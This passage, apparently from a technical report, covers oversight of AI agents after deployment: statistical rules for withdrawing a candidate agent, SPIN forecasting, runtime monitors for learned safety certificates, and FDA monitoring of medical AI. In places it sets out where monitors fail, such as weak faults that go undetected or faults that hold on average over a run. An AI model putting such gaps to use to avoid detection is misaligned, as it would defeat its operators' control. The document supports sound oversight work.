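Before approval, the candidate has to prove that its loss is within the margin. Afterwards, the oversight layer can keep that rule or reverse it. With δ again for the true difference, candidate minus incumbent, the two choices are:

| Rule | H₀ | H₁ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm | δ ≥ −M | δ < −M | withdraw only if the upper bound is below −M |
| Continuing proof | δ ≤ −M | δ > −M | keep only if the lower bound is above −M |

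The rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same data. Suppose the oversight layer reviews 7,000 alerts each week, 350 of which went to the incumbent. The incumbent completes 90% of its alerts, and the margin is five percentage points.

| Candidate's true loss, in points | Withdrawn in a given week under proof of harm | Withdrawn in a given week under continuing proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 14% |
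| 2 | under 0.1% | 56% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 8 | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 85% | over 99.9% |

If the candidate must keep proving itself to stay in control, one exactly as good as the incumbent would keep control for about seven weeks on average. If control returns to the incumbent only on proof of harm, a candidate eight points worse would pass most weekly reviews. Proving a loss of six points, just outside the margin, would take nearly seven months of pooled data.

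The 2.5% limit applies to each review. Over a year of weekly reviews, a candidate at the margin would have a 73% chance of at least one withdrawal under proof of harm. Cutting the weekly limit to 0.1% reduces this to about 5%, but it lowers the weekly chance of detecting a ten-point loss from 85% to 46%.

Requiring the agent to keep proving itself causes fewer needless withdrawals when there is more data from the incumbent. If the incumbent handles 20% of alerts, this rule almost never withdraws an agent that is equally good, and it withdraws one that is two points worse in 9% of weeks instead of 56%. An agent that can do permanent damage should probably have to keep proving itself, with a larger share of alerts going to the incumbent. If an agent's mistakes are easy to fix, it is reasonable to withdraw it only on proof of harm, and an inconclusive week can lead to a larger share for the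 incumbent the next week.

### Forecasting the comparison before approval

Both rules react to losses that have already happened. SPIN, which Chandak and colleagues published in 2020, is designed to anticipate them. It approves a candidate only if a forecast shows, with high confidence, that the candidate will do at least as well as the incumbent at a chosen future time.

1. Importance sampling estimates how each policy would have scored in every past episode.
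2. A regression fits a smooth curve to each policy's estimates and extends it to the future time.
3. The *wild bootstrap* flips the signs of the regression errors at random and refits the curve many times, to measure how uncertain the forecast is.
4. The candidate passes if its lower bound for that time is above the incumbent's upper bound.

Suppose a candidate would have fallen steadily from 96% to 88% over the past ten weeks, while the incumbent stayed at 90%. The candidate's average is 92%, so an ordinary test would favour it, even though the trend favours the incumbent.

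Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests changed with the seasons, and on simulated diabetes patients whose response to insulin changed. For the recommender system, the table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the incumbent. The target was at most 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecast with no safety test |
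|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test did worst when change was slow. Fast change made the scores so variable that the test usually couldn't reach the confidence level required to approve anything, but under slow change it reached that level and gave wrong approvals. SPIN slightly exceeded its target when change was faster. Its intervals are only guaranteed for large samples, and it reused test data to save episodes. When nothing changed, it improved on the incumbent less than the ordinary method did.

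The method assumes that performance follows a smooth trend and that the agent's own actions don't cause the change. It can't predict that a tool will break overnight. In later work, Feng and co-authors simulated medical software whose rankings changed over time, and the methods in two papers from October 2026 check a system while it runs instead of forecasting its performance.

### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

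Those two papers are about monitoring *safety certificates*. One common kind is a function B that assigns a number to each state of a system. B is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it doesn't rise from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B's starting value. If B starts at 0.05, at most 5% of runs can become unsafe, because B reaches at least 1 in each of those runs and its average over all runs can't exceed 0.05.

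When a program learns B from data or a simulation, the condition on the average may fail in the real system. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test that condition during each run. Their monitor observes the state at every step, computes the change in B, and plays the same kind of betting game as an e-process, multiplying its wealth by

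1 + λ × (new B − old B)

The null hypothesis is that the expected change is zero or less. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest allowed probability of a false alarm in a run. The monitor can also vary this threshold during the run to favour early or late alarms.

One experiment tested this on a robot arm whose learned controller did three household tasks, with α set to 10%. In 180 runs, the experiment included deliberate faults, such as rotated commands or a push to the arm's hand. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints.

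| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the safe area |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 46% |
| Lower early in the run | 27% | 11% |
| Constant | 10% | 22% |
| Higher early in the run | 10% | 36% |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault, although the guarantee would have allowed many. Some faults still made the arm leave the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

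An alarm means that the data no longer support the certificate, not that an accident is about to happen. In another of their simulations, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, apply a similar test to a wider family of certificates, including ones for reaching a target. They also show how many observations are enough to detect a persistent fault:

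N = (8/ε²) × ln[1/(α × c × β)]

Here ε is the average evidence per observation on a scale where a score can be at most 1, c is the wealth placed on a suitable bet when the fault begins, and β is the accepted chance of missing the fault. With ε = 0.1, α = 5%, c = 1 and β = 10%, about 4,240 observations are enough. This number is more sensitive to the strength of the fault than to the false-alarm limit. A fault half as strong needs four times as many observations, whereas a false-alarm limit ten times stricter needs only 43% more.

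Their experiments show the same difficulty. When they weakened one controller by 5%, the monitors detected the fault in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs, but they detected a 20% weakening every time. In a simulated building with a heating fault, the certificate failed in some states but held on average over the run. Monitors that pooled all past observations, or favoured recent ones, never detected the fault, while one that gave more weight to observations from similar states detected it in all 50 runs.

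A valid certificate limits the chance of an unsafe state, but it involves no comparison with the incumbent and so is not evidence of non-inferiority. For example, a robot arm that never moves can satisfy its certificate and complete no tasks. The oversight layer therefore needs both a certificate monitor to detect dangerous states and a retained control group to detect lost performance.

### Medical AI after approval

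Regulators and hospitals face the same problem with medical software. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and argue for tests with stated error rates. They propose first testing whether the patients have changed, or whether the relationship between their data and their diagnoses has. If so, they propose testing whether performance has dropped and looking for the groups of patients affected.

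The performance test uses

H₀: M_before − M_after ≤ τ

H₁: M_before − M_after > τ

where M is the software's score and τ is the largest acceptable drop. Dolin and colleagues recommend this test for demonstrating sustained performance, but its hypotheses presume that performance is acceptable. Failing to reject H₀ may only mean that there were too few confirmed diagnoses, which they acknowledge are scarce and slow to arrive. A before-and-after comparison also has no retained control group, so it can't show whether the previous method would now do better. Testing for changes in the patients helps to explain a drop but doesn't fill that gap. Their proposal covers software that makes predictions, and they leave language models and agents to future work.

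Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers can submit a plan for changing such software along with the original application. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The IMDRF (2025), an international group of regulators, says that the plan should include acceptance criteria from the start.

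According to the device design company StarFish Medical, the plan must compare the modified model with the original and consider the combined effect of all the changes. The original model plays a similar role to the fixed reference that protects against biocreep. The plan also explains how the manufacturer will monitor performance after an update. But it covers changes to the software, and performance can also fall when only the patients change.

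Few manufacturers had such plans when the FDA issued the guidance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them documented for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024. Only three of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025 had been tested on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

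*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had been recalled and 5.2% had reported adverse events. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. However, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's database of adverse events had many missing, vague or misleading entries, so a low rate of reports is weak evidence of safety.

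The rules for newer systems are not yet settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. It received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). On 3 December the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

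### What returning control cannot undo

Withdrawing the candidate prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. The incumbent can't recall a leaked file or restore a database that has no backup. With the 5% share in the earlier example, the candidate causes about 790 extra failures before the test detects that it is worse than the incumbent. If some of those failures are permanent, the oversight layer needs hard limits on the candidate's actions, because no withdrawal test will be fast enough to prevent them.

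The incumbent also has to take over from whatever situation the candidate has created. Unlike the Boeing 777's normal controller, a learned agent may leave the range that its backup can handle. For example, it may reorganise a company's servers in a way that works well for itself but that the incumbent has never seen. Tasks in progress pose a similar problem, since an agent that completes 90% of the alerts it handles from the start may do much worse when it takes over halfway through.

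Even with a clean handover, the incumbent may no longer be a safe fallback:

- The tasks may have changed so much that it now does worse than the candidate.
- Its tools, passwords or data formats may be out of date.
- The company may have cut its capacity, so that it can handle 50 alerts a day but not 1,000.
- The staff who knew how to run it may have left.

Leaving 5% of the alerts with the incumbent would expose the first two problems and keep some staff in practice. It wouldn't show whether the incumbent can handle the full load, so the company should occasionally give the incumbent all the alerts for an hour.

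If neither agent is safe, the oversight layer needs a third option, such as stopping or calling a person. Stopping suited the robot arm, although only 5.6% of the faulty runs completed their task with the stop, compared with 6.7% without it. An aircraft in flight cannot stop in this way.

Someone also needs the authority to act. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes between overriding a single action, suspending a device across a unit and deciding that it is safe to use again, and it suggests drills to test the arrangements. Reinstating a learned agent should require a new non-inferiority test on fresh tasks, because the withdrawal has shown that the original approval no longer applies.
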